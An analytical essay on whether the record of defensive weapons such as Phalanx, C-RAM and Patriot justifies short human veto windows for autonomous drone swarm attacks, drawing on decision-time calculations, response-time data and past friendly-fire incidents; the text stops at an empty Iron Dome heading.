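# Do air and missile defence systems justify short veto windows for drone swarm attacks?

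## What a veto window is and why defensive weapons are cited

Some weapons can select a target and fire at it without waiting for a person's approval. Armed forces have used them since the early 1980s, mostly to defend ships, bases and towns against missiles and shells, and an operator usually watches them and can stop them. Arms makers now offer the same arrangement for attacks with drone swarms, meaning several drones that coordinate and share tasks without a pilot for each. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants to put its scattered drone programmes under one new command, with a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

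The time an operator gets to object can be short in both uses, but for different reasons. Suppose a missile is flying low over the sea towards a warship whose last defence is an automatic gun. The missile is seconds from the hull when it comes within the gun's range. An officer who wants to stop the gun has only those seconds, because the missile will reach the ship if the crew hold fire while they think.

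Now suppose that a swarm of armed drones searching the countryside finds a military truck parked under some trees. The supervisor's screen shows the truck and a countdown, and the swarm will attack in ten seconds unless the supervisor objects. The truck's engine is cold, and the drones have enough battery to circle for half an hour. Whoever wrote the software or the orders chose ten seconds and could have chosen five minutes.

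### Who decides, and what happens if nobody answers

Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so it helps to describe them by what the person does. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves the engagement, which is the use of a weapon against one particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless a human supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the engagement or stands by to stop it.

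Israel's Harpy comes close to that last case. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over an area before it attacks, built to find and attack enemy radars. According to Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer told Saxon that a person always takes part in acquiring targets, but its promotional material said Harpy found and destroyed radars autonomously.

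The roboticist Noel Sharkey devised a finer scale with five levels of control, which Bode and Watts (2021) applied to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The table gives their version and adds the default action, which is whether the system fires or holds fire if the person does not respond.

| Level | What the person does | Default action | Place in the loop, according to Bode and Watts |
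|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | Hold | In |
| (b) | Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | Hold | In |
| (c) | Approves or refuses a target that a program has selected | Hold | On |
| (d) | Has a limited time to veto a target that a program has selected | Fire | On |
| (e) | Takes no part; the program selects and attacks | Fire | Out |

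Bode and Watts classify level (c) as on the loop because the person only reacts to a target that the machine proposes. Under the definitions above, it is in the loop, since the weapon cannot fire without approval. But Bode and Watts argue that the two middle levels can merge in air defence, because when the system works at machine speed, the approval that the rules require becomes, in practice, a brief veto. An operator with no time to examine the target can do little more than accept or reject the machine's proposal.

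American officials made a related point in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They wrote that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement, if any. Requiring approval still differs from allowing a veto, because if the operator freezes or looks away, only the weapon that needs a veto to stop it will fire.

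Sharkey rejects both. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he calls full deliberation the ideal, allows that choosing from a list could be acceptable, and rules out any lower level of human control. His case against approval alone rests partly on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators whose task was to approve it became significantly less accurate. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people come to trust the machine's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

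Sharkey argues that a short veto window makes matters worse because hurried people fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which resolves ambiguity too soon and overlooks missing information. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone takes a moment to look around and sees a wolf going after the man's goats.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's five levels but reworded the fourth. In their version, a person supervises the program and can override its choices and abort the attack. The new wording does not mention restricted time, so it covers a supervisor with two seconds to act as well as one with half an hour. Sharkey's objection applies most strongly to the two-second case, so the length of the veto needs its own term.

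### The veto window, and who sets its length

The veto window is the time between a system's announcement that it will engage a target and the last moment at which a person can stop it. Both ends depend on the equipment. The window opens earlier if the system announces a target as soon as its sensors pick it out than if it waits until it is ready to fire. It closes once shells are fired, because nobody can call them back, but some drones let the operator break off during the approach. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, describes one such drone, the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition that fits in a soldier's backpack. According to its manufacturer, the operator must approve each strike and can still call it off if, for example, a civilian enters the area.

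An operator can spend only part of the veto window judging the target. In a ten-second window, an operator who takes three seconds to notice and read the alert and one second to reach the button has six seconds left to judge the target. If five alerts arrive together, the operator has to judge all five targets in those six seconds.

The length of the window and the default action are separate settings. A designer could build a weapon that fires if its supervisor has not responded within ten minutes, or one that holds fire after ten seconds without a response. The dispute is about weapons that combine a short window with firing by default.

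The reason a veto window is short matters as much as its length. The ship's officer faces an imposed time limit, set by the enemy's action and by physics, such as the arrival of a missile. The time limit on the swarm's supervisor is chosen, because a designer or commander could have made it longer with acceptable drawbacks.

Much depends on what counts as an "acceptable cost", and real cases will be less clear than the parked truck. A truck can drive off, and circling drones use up their batteries and may be spotted by the enemy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A commander would want to strike before the tanks disappear, but the information used to approve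 the attack is now out of date, so somebody ought to look again.

Crews using defensive weapons can't control how fast the missiles fly, but they also have a choice, because they decide when to hand over to the machine. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described the Phalanx naval gun to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He explained that if too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on the algorithm and let it hit them.

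Designers of attacking weapons have more freedom. Saxon argued that they should slow autonomous weapons to a speed at which people can reason and apply the law, and warned that larger and faster swarms would make human reasoning impossible, or nearly so, while they operate. People also decide whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, and the same aircraft could serve under either rule. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones from the American arms company Anduril, which can find and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

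### Four defensive systems

Four systems carry most of the defensive record.

Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that gives warships a last, short-range defence against anti-ship missiles. It can also fire at aircraft and small boats. The US Navy developed it after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and by 2017 its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries, according to Bode and Watts.

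C-RAM, short for Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar, brings the Phalanx gun ashore. It protects military bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs.

Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and other populated places. It fires small guided missiles at short-range rockets and shells.

Patriot, a US Army system that several allies also use, has a much longer range and defends troops, bases and cities. It shoots at ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft, so some of its targets have people on board.

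How much an operator can stop depends on the system and the mode the crew select. But in each case something hostile is already in the air, or the operators believe it is, and the harm from waiting depends on the enemy's attack.

### The precedent argument

The precedent argument, in its simplest form, is that armed forces already use weapons that fire unless someone vetoes them, and since the world accepts those weapons in defence, it should accept them in attack.

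In their 2018 paper, American officials cited Phalanx, Patriot and the Aegis warship-defence system as cases where less human involvement may be more appropriate, because the machine hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. They added that as engineers improve autonomous functions, these will probably be more appropriate than manual control in more situations. Although the officials did not mention attacks by drone swarms, their wording does not limit these new situations to defence. Watts records that in 2020 the American delegation to the same talks added that states had decades of practice with autonomous functions in weapons.

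The claim that such weapons already exist is closely related to, but distinct from, the claim that they are therefore acceptable in some new use.

Hardly anyone disputes that militaries have deployed autonomous weapons. By Horowitz's count, about forty have done so since the early 1980s. He concluded only that people who want to bar AI from weapons need to word their proposals carefully to avoid banning systems that most of them approve of. Not all of the existing weapons are defensive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Harpy-type loitering munitions alongside Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Such a list shows that militaries have fielded both kinds of weapon, but not whether they were right to do so.

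The acceptability claim also assumes that whatever makes the old use acceptable is present in the new one. People accept the defensive systems for more than one reason. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Saxon quotes, wrote in 2015 that at least thirty countries had supervised defensive systems for situations in which the time may be too short for a human to respond adequately. Bode and Watts report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, treated Phalanx and Iron Dome as unproblematic for other reasons: they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. Depending on which reason they rely on, people will ask whether time is short in a swarm attack or what, or whom, the swarm will hit.

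Bode and Watts agree that air defence has set a precedent, but they think it is a bad one. They argue that over decades of use, militaries have come to regard a small and hurried human role as normal, without any public debate about whether it should be.

It is possible to accept the use of AI in missile defence and still oppose fully autonomous weapons in general, as a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. But a spokesman told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would permit missile defence.

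Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, found that position unworkable. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves ninety seconds for a response, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He recalled that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm. It is unclear from the reported remarks whether that swarm was attacking or under attack, and Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Michael wanted permission for all lawful uses because he could not predict every use the military would need over the next twenty years. In both of his detailed examples, an enemy attack limits the time to respond, but the permission he sought would also cover uses without that time limit.

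The question is whether the record of defensive systems justifies letting an attacking swarm fire by default after a short veto window. The answer depends partly on how supervision has worked in defence, particularly whether operators could stop a mistaken engagement in the time they had. It also depends on whether a justification based on a time limit imposed by the enemy still holds when a designer or commander has chosen the limit, and on how often an attacker actually faces an enemy-imposed limit.

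## How an incoming threat fixes the time for a human decision

How long an operator can spend deciding whether to shoot at an incoming missile depends on distances and speeds, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate. The interceptor, meaning the shell or missile that the defender fires, has to hit the threat while it is still far enough away to do little harm. It needs time to get there. Before that, the radar and computer need time to follow the threat and work out what it is. A person can use whatever time is left:

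*human window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ closing speed − time to track and classify − interceptor flight time*

The detection range is the distance at which the defender's sensors first pick up the threat. It can be much shorter than a radar's advertised range, because a missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. The last useful intercept range is the closest point at which a hit still protects the target. If a gun breaks up a missile too near a ship, the fragments and burning fuel still hit the hull. Closing speed is how fast the gap between threat and target shrinks. Dividing the distance between the two ranges by the closing speed gives the total time the defender has for the whole response.

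The machine uses some of that time to track and classify the incoming object. The radar takes several readings to establish its course, and the computer compares its speed, height and heading with the criteria for a hostile object. Interceptor flight time is the time from firing to impact.

The result is the longest time a person could take to approve or veto the shot. The actual veto window may be shorter, because the machine may fire as soon as it is ready.

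### A close-in example

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile at 5 km, and the ship's gun has to hit it before it comes within 1.5 km. (The figures here are illustrative and do not describe a particular gun.) At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers the 3.5 km between those points in 11.7 seconds. Tracking the missile, classifying it and the flight of the shells take six seconds in total, which leaves the operator about 5.7. An operator who takes four seconds to read the alert and reach the button has less than two seconds to judge the target.

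At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the 3.5 km in 3.9 seconds. That leaves no time for a human decision, and even the automatic system is two seconds too late. If the radar picked the missile up at 7 km, the gun could respond in time on its own, with a tenth of a second to spare. The only human decision that can help the ship is the earlier one to switch on the automatic mode.

With these figures, the operator has no time to decide if the threat travels at about 580 metres per second or faster. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second would leave the same operator and gun 64 seconds for the decision.

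### Mortar bombs, rockets and ballistic missiles

Public figures allow rough estimates for other threats. Germany built the MANTIS gun system to protect its bases in Afghanistan. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists its range as 3 km and its response time as four to five seconds. If a mortar bomb approaches at 200 metres per second, the radar detects it at 3 km and the gun has to hit it before it comes within 1 km, there are ten seconds in total. The system takes five seconds to respond and the shells take about one to reach the bomb, which leaves about four for a human decision. A radar that detected the bomb at 5 km would give the person another ten seconds.

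The catalogue quotes General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defence forces, on short-range rockets. After a 2018 Iron Dome launch, he said "we had five seconds to decide", although the system had in fact reacted to heavy machine-gun fire. Five seconds is plausible for a rocket fired from close by. At an assumed average speed of 300 metres per second, a rocket launched from 4 km away lands after 13 seconds, and the defence system and its interceptor take up some of that time. A rocket launched from 40 km away takes more than two minutes.

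The best public account of a ballistic missile attack comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, fired at merchant ships and American warships. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records what two officers told CBS in February 2024. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the missiles flew at about 3,000 miles an hour and a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, gave the same figure and said he could detect a missile one to two minutes before impact. On those numbers, the captain has between 8 and 25 per cent of the time from detection to impact to decide, and the other terms in the formula take up the rest.

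The Palestine Chronicle quotes Cooper as telling CBS that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact. At the speed he gave, a missile covers just over 60 miles in that time. Some Houthi missiles have a range of about 300 miles and would take around six minutes to fly that far. The time available to a captain would depend on when a radar detected the launch.

In the two officers' account, the captain decides whether to shoot, within a limit of 9 to 15 seconds. A navy therefore does not have to let its weapons fire by default just because the limit is that short. But the crew needs to have rehearsed the decision, and several missiles arriving together would be much harder to handle this way.

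The time for a human decision therefore ranges from none to several minutes, depending on the threat and how far away the defender detects it. An argument for short veto windows based on supersonic missiles does not apply to slow drones, even when the same gun shoots at both.

### How fast the machines respond

Watts and Bode's catalogue of 28 air defence systems accompanies their 2021 study of human control. It lists response times where they could find them. A response time is the time a system in automatic mode can take from detecting a target to engaging it.

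| System | Country of origin | Type | Reported response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M | Russia | Close-in | 3–6 seconds |
| MANTIS | Germany | Close-in | 4–5 seconds |
| Pantsir-S1 | Russia | Close-in | 4–6 seconds |
| Goalkeeper | Netherlands | Close-in | 5–6 seconds |
| Crotale NG | France | Close-in | 6 seconds |
| Rapier FSC | United Kingdom | Close-in | 6 seconds |
| Tor-M1 | Russia | Area defence | 5–8 seconds |
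| S-400 | Russia | Area defence | 9–10 seconds |
| Buk-M2 | Russia | Area defence | 10–12 seconds |
| HQ-9 | China | Area defence | About 15 seconds |

A close-in system's response time is how long the machine needs before it can fire. The formula subtracts this time, so a faster machine leaves more time for a person to decide, provided that the machine waits. Bode and Watts instead treat the response time as the time for the decision when they sum up these systems as taking around six seconds and ask how anyone could deliberate and, if necessary, abort in that time. Against the 300-metre-per-second missile, the gun could hold fire for 5.7 seconds and still hit in time. If its designers make it fire as soon as it is ready, the operator loses those seconds and has only the part of the response time that follows the alert. The designers have a good reason to do this, since an early burst leaves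 time for another if the first one misses, but part of the operator's time limit then comes from their choice rather than from the incoming missile.

These figures are uncertain because Watts and Bode had to rely on open sources, including brochures, ministry factsheets and press reports. They ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. The Kashtan-M figure comes from its manufacturer, and the HQ-9 figure from Chinese media. Makers and ministries may overstate or understate what a system does, and they seldom publish failed tests. The rules of engagement, the orders that say when and against what a force may use its weapons, are often secret too, and a system that can fire automatically in six seconds may rarely be used that way.

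The catalogue gives no response time for Phalanx, C-RAM, Patriot or Iron Dome, but it does give distances for Phalanx. The search radar picks up a missile at 10 miles, a second radar locks on at 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would reach firing range about 43 seconds after the search radar picks it up and 16 seconds after lock-on. At 900 metres per second, the times are 14 and 5 seconds. At either speed, an operator would have nearly three times as long if the console announced the target at first contact rather than at lock-on.

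### Seventeen steps before impact

Deciding to fire involves more than one judgement. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, breaks a missile defence engagement into 17 steps, from collecting sensor data to authorising a second shot. It uses public data to calculate how much time each pairing of threat and radar allows, then divides that time among the steps.

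In the paper's slowest case, an early-warning radar detects a Chinese WZ-8 drone from thousands of kilometres away, which leaves 58.65 minutes, or almost three and a half minutes for each step. In the fastest, a warship's own radar detects a Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile at 310 km, which leaves 1.51 minutes, or about five seconds for each step.

In a middle case of 9.72 minutes, the team first set the level of automation for each step according to how much harm a mistake could do. For the two steps they judged riskiest, checking how close friendly forces are to the engagement and choosing how to attack, the computer would offer options and a person would decide. With those settings, the missile got through in all 1,000 simulated runs. When the team raised the automation of six steps, including both of the riskiest, the defence succeeded in all 1,000. In the fastest case they automated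 every step, and the defence succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs.

These success rates largely reflect what Jones and colleagues put into the model. They divided the hour available in the drone case by 17 and used the result, about three and a half minutes, as the time a person needs for each step. They did not time people making these decisions. They calculated the machine's speed the same way, using the fastest case. The *Mason*'s captain expects to decide in 9 to 15 seconds, so three and a half minutes is a poor guide to what a trained crew needs under attack. In the simulation, sensors also never miss and every shot hits.

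It was too generous in another respect, because it assumed the weapon would engage one second after the order, which left out most of the interceptor's flight. Suppose the ship's crew wants to hit the DF-17 50 km away, using an interceptor that flies at the speed the study gives for the Navy's Standard Missile 2. The DF-17 takes 76 seconds to get from 310 km to 50 km, and the interceptor needs 42 seconds to reach the same point. That leaves 34 seconds for tracking, classifying and every human judgement.

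Despite these weaknesses, the model shows clearly that a delay in one step leaves less time for the others, because the steps run one after another. When time is short, automation saves the most time on the judgements that people most want to keep in human hands.

### What defenders can choose

Defenders set several terms in the formula long before an attack, when they buy, place and link their radars and train their crews.

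Detection range matters most for how long a person has to decide. By the study's figures, a DF-17 fired from its maximum range flies for 12.15 minutes, and the ship's radar detects it only for the last minute and a half. An early-warning radar in the right place, with a network to carry its data to the ship, could in principle give the crew most of the other ten and a half minutes. *Surviving the Deadly Skies* (2021), a report from the Dutch research institute HCSS, includes finding threats as early as possible in the defender's basic task and says that different stages call for different types of sensor. In the close-in example, giving the operator ten seconds against the 900-metre-per-second missile would require detecting it at about 16 km instead of 5 km.

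Early-warning radars can give a crew more time, but they are expensive, and a low-flying missile can stay below a distant radar's horizon. A crew that depends on a network for warning also loses those extra minutes if the enemy jams the network. Some of these drawbacks are large enough that a navy could reasonably choose to accept a short window for human decisions instead.

A second layer of interceptors makes hesitation less dangerous. If a ship has only a gun, an officer who waits too long loses the only shot. If it also has long-range missiles, the crew can pass up the first chance to fire while they check the target, and still have the gun. The day before CBS visited the *Mason*, another American destroyer used its close-in gun to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have reached the ship in about five seconds. Outer layers are also expensive.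 By the time of the CBS visit, the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles, at up to $4 million each, some of them at drones worth about $10,000.

Staffing and equipment affect how much an operator can do with the seconds available. The makers of Crotale added a thermal camera, which, according to their sales manager, lets the operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone when the radar shows only that something is flying. Crews also have to stay ready for long periods. Task & Purpose reports that the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, and that the crew of the destroyer USS *Carney* had seconds to detect a missile threat and decide how to engage it. Having too few trained people on watch reduces the crew's useful time, just as a weaker radar does.

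The time available for a decision also depends on where a commander takes the ship. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Bode and Watts recount that the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and that the crew decided to fire at 10:51. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the "compression of time" had left the captain an extremely short decision window. The ship's Aegis system had a long-range radar that was supposed to give its operators more time to decide. But the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats close to the airfield from which Flight 655 had just taken off, so its operators lost that extra time.

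American commanders had also become less willing to wait. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had observed the jet for an hour without engaging it. The Navy then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, giving captains more freedom to fire first.

The crew of the *Vincennes* faced a time limit only because they mistook an airliner for a fighter, as no air attack was under way. Patriot crews in Iraq made a similar mistake with allied jets in 2003. A formula based on a missile's arrival time does not help a crew determine whether the object on the screen is a missile, and extra time is most valuable when they have misidentified it. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data as the *Vincennes*, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Specialists on the *Sides* recognised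 the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the same moment as the *Vincennes* launched its missiles.

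## What operators can stop in Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome

Crews can restrain an automatic weapon before an attack or during one. Beforehand, they choose its mode, mark out directions in which it must not fire, and set the speeds and courses that count as threatening. These settings apply to every later target, whereas a veto stops a single engagement after the system has picked a target. Keeping a gun in manual mode is therefore a form of control but not a veto. An officer who switches the gun to automatic may have no effective veto.

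Whether these weapons are a good precedent for short veto windows depends on which kind of control kept them safe. If their safety came mostly from settings, years of successful use are weak evidence that a person can stop a mistake in a few seconds.

### Phalanx

Phalanx's search radar scans the sky around the ship, and its computer picks out objects that move like an incoming missile. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says that in an early version under automatic control, the computer ranked the first six threats at about 9,100 metres, well before they came within firing range. In the seconds that follow, a second radar tracks the missile and the computer aims the gun. After the gun fires, the computer assesses whether the target has been destroyed and stops the gun. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a fact sheet on a Pentagon website about the 1991 Gulf War, lists all these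 functions as automatic.

The operator can control the Phalanx gun from a panel in the ship's combat information centre. In manual mode, Phalanx identifies a threat and recommends firing, but fires only if the operator acts. In automatic mode, it fires without the operator's approval, and the operator can veto by using an override that makes it drop the target. The same gun can therefore have a human in the loop (manual mode) or on the loop (automatic mode). Descriptions of Phalanx often mention only the automatic mode. For example, Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, from August 2025, describes a gun that shoots at fast incoming objects without human permission or input.

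The override is of little use once Phalanx has opened fire. The gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second (3,000 to 4,500 a minute), so if an operator reacts one second after the first shot, it has already fired at least 50. To prevent the engagement, the operator has to act while the gun is still tracking the target.

An operator also needs a reason to overrule the computer, and the gun's own radar is unlikely to provide one in those few seconds. The reason would usually come from other sources, such as word that a friendly helicopter is returning or that a neighbouring ship is about to launch decoys. The crew often know this before the track appears, and switching to manual in advance is safer than trying to stop the gun in the seconds before it fires.

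Keeping Phalanx from firing on its own can also be dangerous, as the Iraqi attack on the USS *Stark* in 1987 showed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put the gun in standby mode at about 21:08, around the time they sent the jet a second radio warning. A lookout then saw a missile coming and told the combat information centre, but nobody there told the officer directing the ship's defence. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

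The *Stark*'s Phalanx was in standby, so it could not fire until someone changed its setting, and the lookout's warning never reached the officer who could have ordered the change. In automatic mode the gun would not have needed that warning, although it might still have missed. The attack on the *Stark* is good evidence for letting a ship's last defence fire by default when an attack is likely.

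Phalanx's best-known recent success came on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* used it to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that this was the gun's first use since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles the previous year. In *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship, whereas destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more.

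Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defence official would not explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. None of the three reports mentions which mode the gun was in, so an operator may have fired it, watched it fire or had no part in the engagement. The *Gravely*'s escape is evidence that Phalanx can hit a cruise missile at the last moment, but it doesn't show whether anyone was supervising the gun.

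### Two Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* was bombarding Iraqi positions, with the frigate USS *Jarrett* two to three miles away. The *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the *Missouri*. One went through the outer metal and a guest berth, but nobody was injured. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the burst to a malfunction but doesn't explain what failed.

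Accounts differ on whether the ships were under attack. GulfLINK places the burst in the engagement in which a British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the *Missouri*'s chaff later that afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left. In this version, another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a likely missile. If that is correct, the crews were rushing to respond to a false alarm.

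In either version, the automation caused the accident. People had chosen automatic mode, but nobody ordered the burst. A veto would probably have come too late, because a quick burst is over before an operator can read an alert and reach the control. If the *Jarrett*'s crew had set the gun not to fire towards the *Missouri*, it could not have hit her, however the radar classified the chaff. That setting would have left a gap in the *Jarrett*'s own defence, but a captain can weigh that risk before combat begins.

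Five years later, a human order led Phalanx to shoot down an American aircraft. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6 bomber was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri*. The ship's Phalanx hit the bomber instead. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yuugiri* rescued them.

The next day a Japanese navy official suggested that a mechanical problem might be to blame, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But that October, the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese inquiry had found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake.

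The gunnery officer had time to check. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which draws on news and unofficial sources, puts the A-6 bomber's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it. At that speed, the target would have reached the A-6's position 31 to 34 seconds later. Nobody was attacking the *Yuugiri*, so waiting half a minute would not have harmed the crew.

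Here a veto could have prevented the accident, since the captain could have countermanded the order before the gun fired, but he would have had to realise that it was wrong. Phalanx has since gained infrared and optical cameras that point where the gun points, and The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that they help crews identify a target by sight. The person with the veto therefore no longer has to judge a target by its radar track alone.

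Operators may fail to intervene even when they have minutes to do so. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* used missiles, not Phalanx, to shoot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting. Investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, a duty officer, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. An order during those minutes might have come too late to save that jet, but it would have protected any other aircraft the crew had mistaken for missiles.

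### C-RAM

On land, the Phalanx gun has more friendly people and aircraft around it, and the Army requires a human decision between detection and firing. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a field manual on short-range air defence, describes the equipment. A small radar covers every direction out to about 7.5 km. When it detects a rocket, shell or mortar bomb, it estimates where the projectile was fired from and where it will land. Command software compares the track with data from other sensors and alerts both the gun crew and the people who run the base's warning system. The gun's own radar starts to track a projectile closely only if the projectile threatens the defended area.

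The crew then have to decide whether to fire. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex*, an article from the American military's media service, DVIDS, describes the procedure at a large base in Baghdad during the Iraq war. Soldiers in an engagement centre processed the tracks, and an officer called the battle captain gave the order to fire if the airspace was clear and the projectile met the known criteria for a rocket or mortar attack. The battle captain interviewed put the decision time at "seconds". The crew fired the guns remotely, though an armed sailor stood by each one around the clock.

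Other Army accounts describe a similar role. In *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, Brabenec (2009) described a sergeant watching the airspace on a radar monitor while Navy technicians waited for his word to engage. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, written after the system had reached Afghanistan, describes a human operator certifying the target. The 2022 manual says the gun can detect and engage targets autonomously, but it also describes the platoon leader working with the base commander to get authorisation to engage. The equipment seems able to fire on its own, but the crews in these accounts kept a human in the decision to fire, and in Baghdad the gun held fire unless the battle captain gave the order.

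C-RAM crews had only seconds to act but still required a person's approval to fire, as destroyer captains did in the Red Sea. This weakens C-RAM as a precedent for firing by default.

That approval could be shallow. A battle captain with a few seconds cannot independently check that a track is a mortar bomb and has to trust the computer, so Bode and Watts's objection to approval at machine speed applies here. But the captain also has to judge whether the airspace is clear, because a gun firing at a correctly identified mortar bomb can still hit a helicopter landing behind it. People in an operations centre can keep track of friendly aircraft continuously, before any projectile appears, so most of the work behind that judgement is done by the time the captain needs it.

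Soldiers add further protection when they install the gun by mapping the directions it can cover against a "no fire zone". Under the manual, they should place it inside the perimeter, at least 500 metres from the edge where possible. The gun fires self-destructing rounds, according to Military Periscope, a defence reference service, so shells that miss burst in the air instead of landing whole on the surrounding streets.

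C-RAM also warns people on the ground. The Army can sound the alarm on weaker evidence than it needs to fire, because a false alarm only sends soldiers to shelter unnecessarily, while a mistaken shot could bring down an aircraft. People would learn to ignore the alarm if too many warnings were false, and the manual limits warnings to the zone in danger unless the base commander directs otherwise.

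Operators may wait months to do a few seconds of work. Lawrence (2009), in *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets*, described a private in southern Iraq whose shifts had been quiet for six months when the system alerted him to incoming rockets one night. Within seconds he had tracked them and sounded the general alarm. He did his job well, but six quiet months give an operator little practice at making a decision in seconds.

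*Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, records that the warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005 and the gun reached one base that May. It concludes that detection, warning and interception together had been very effective in reducing casualties. That finding does not separate the gun's effect from the alarm's.

Brian Hall, of the Pentagon's Joint Chiefs of Staff, was equally positive at a 2016 meeting recorded in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). He reported that C-RAM had protected people in hundreds of attacks since 2005 and had worked as intended. He called it semi-autonomous, a mix of human decisions and automation with safeguards against unintended use. None of these accounts mentions C-RAM hitting a friendly aircraft, though near misses are unlikely to appear in official reports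 and Army journalism.

Hall also told the meeting that C-RAM's features had been developed for its particular task, and that nobody should take them as principles for other weapons. Two years later, the country he spoke for cited Phalanx and Patriot in a paper to support less human involvement in some weapons. The two positions are compatible, because the country also argued in that paper that the right level of human judgement varies between weapons. But anyone who wants to use C-RAM as a precedent for attack has to explain why Hall's caution does not apply.

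### Iron Dome

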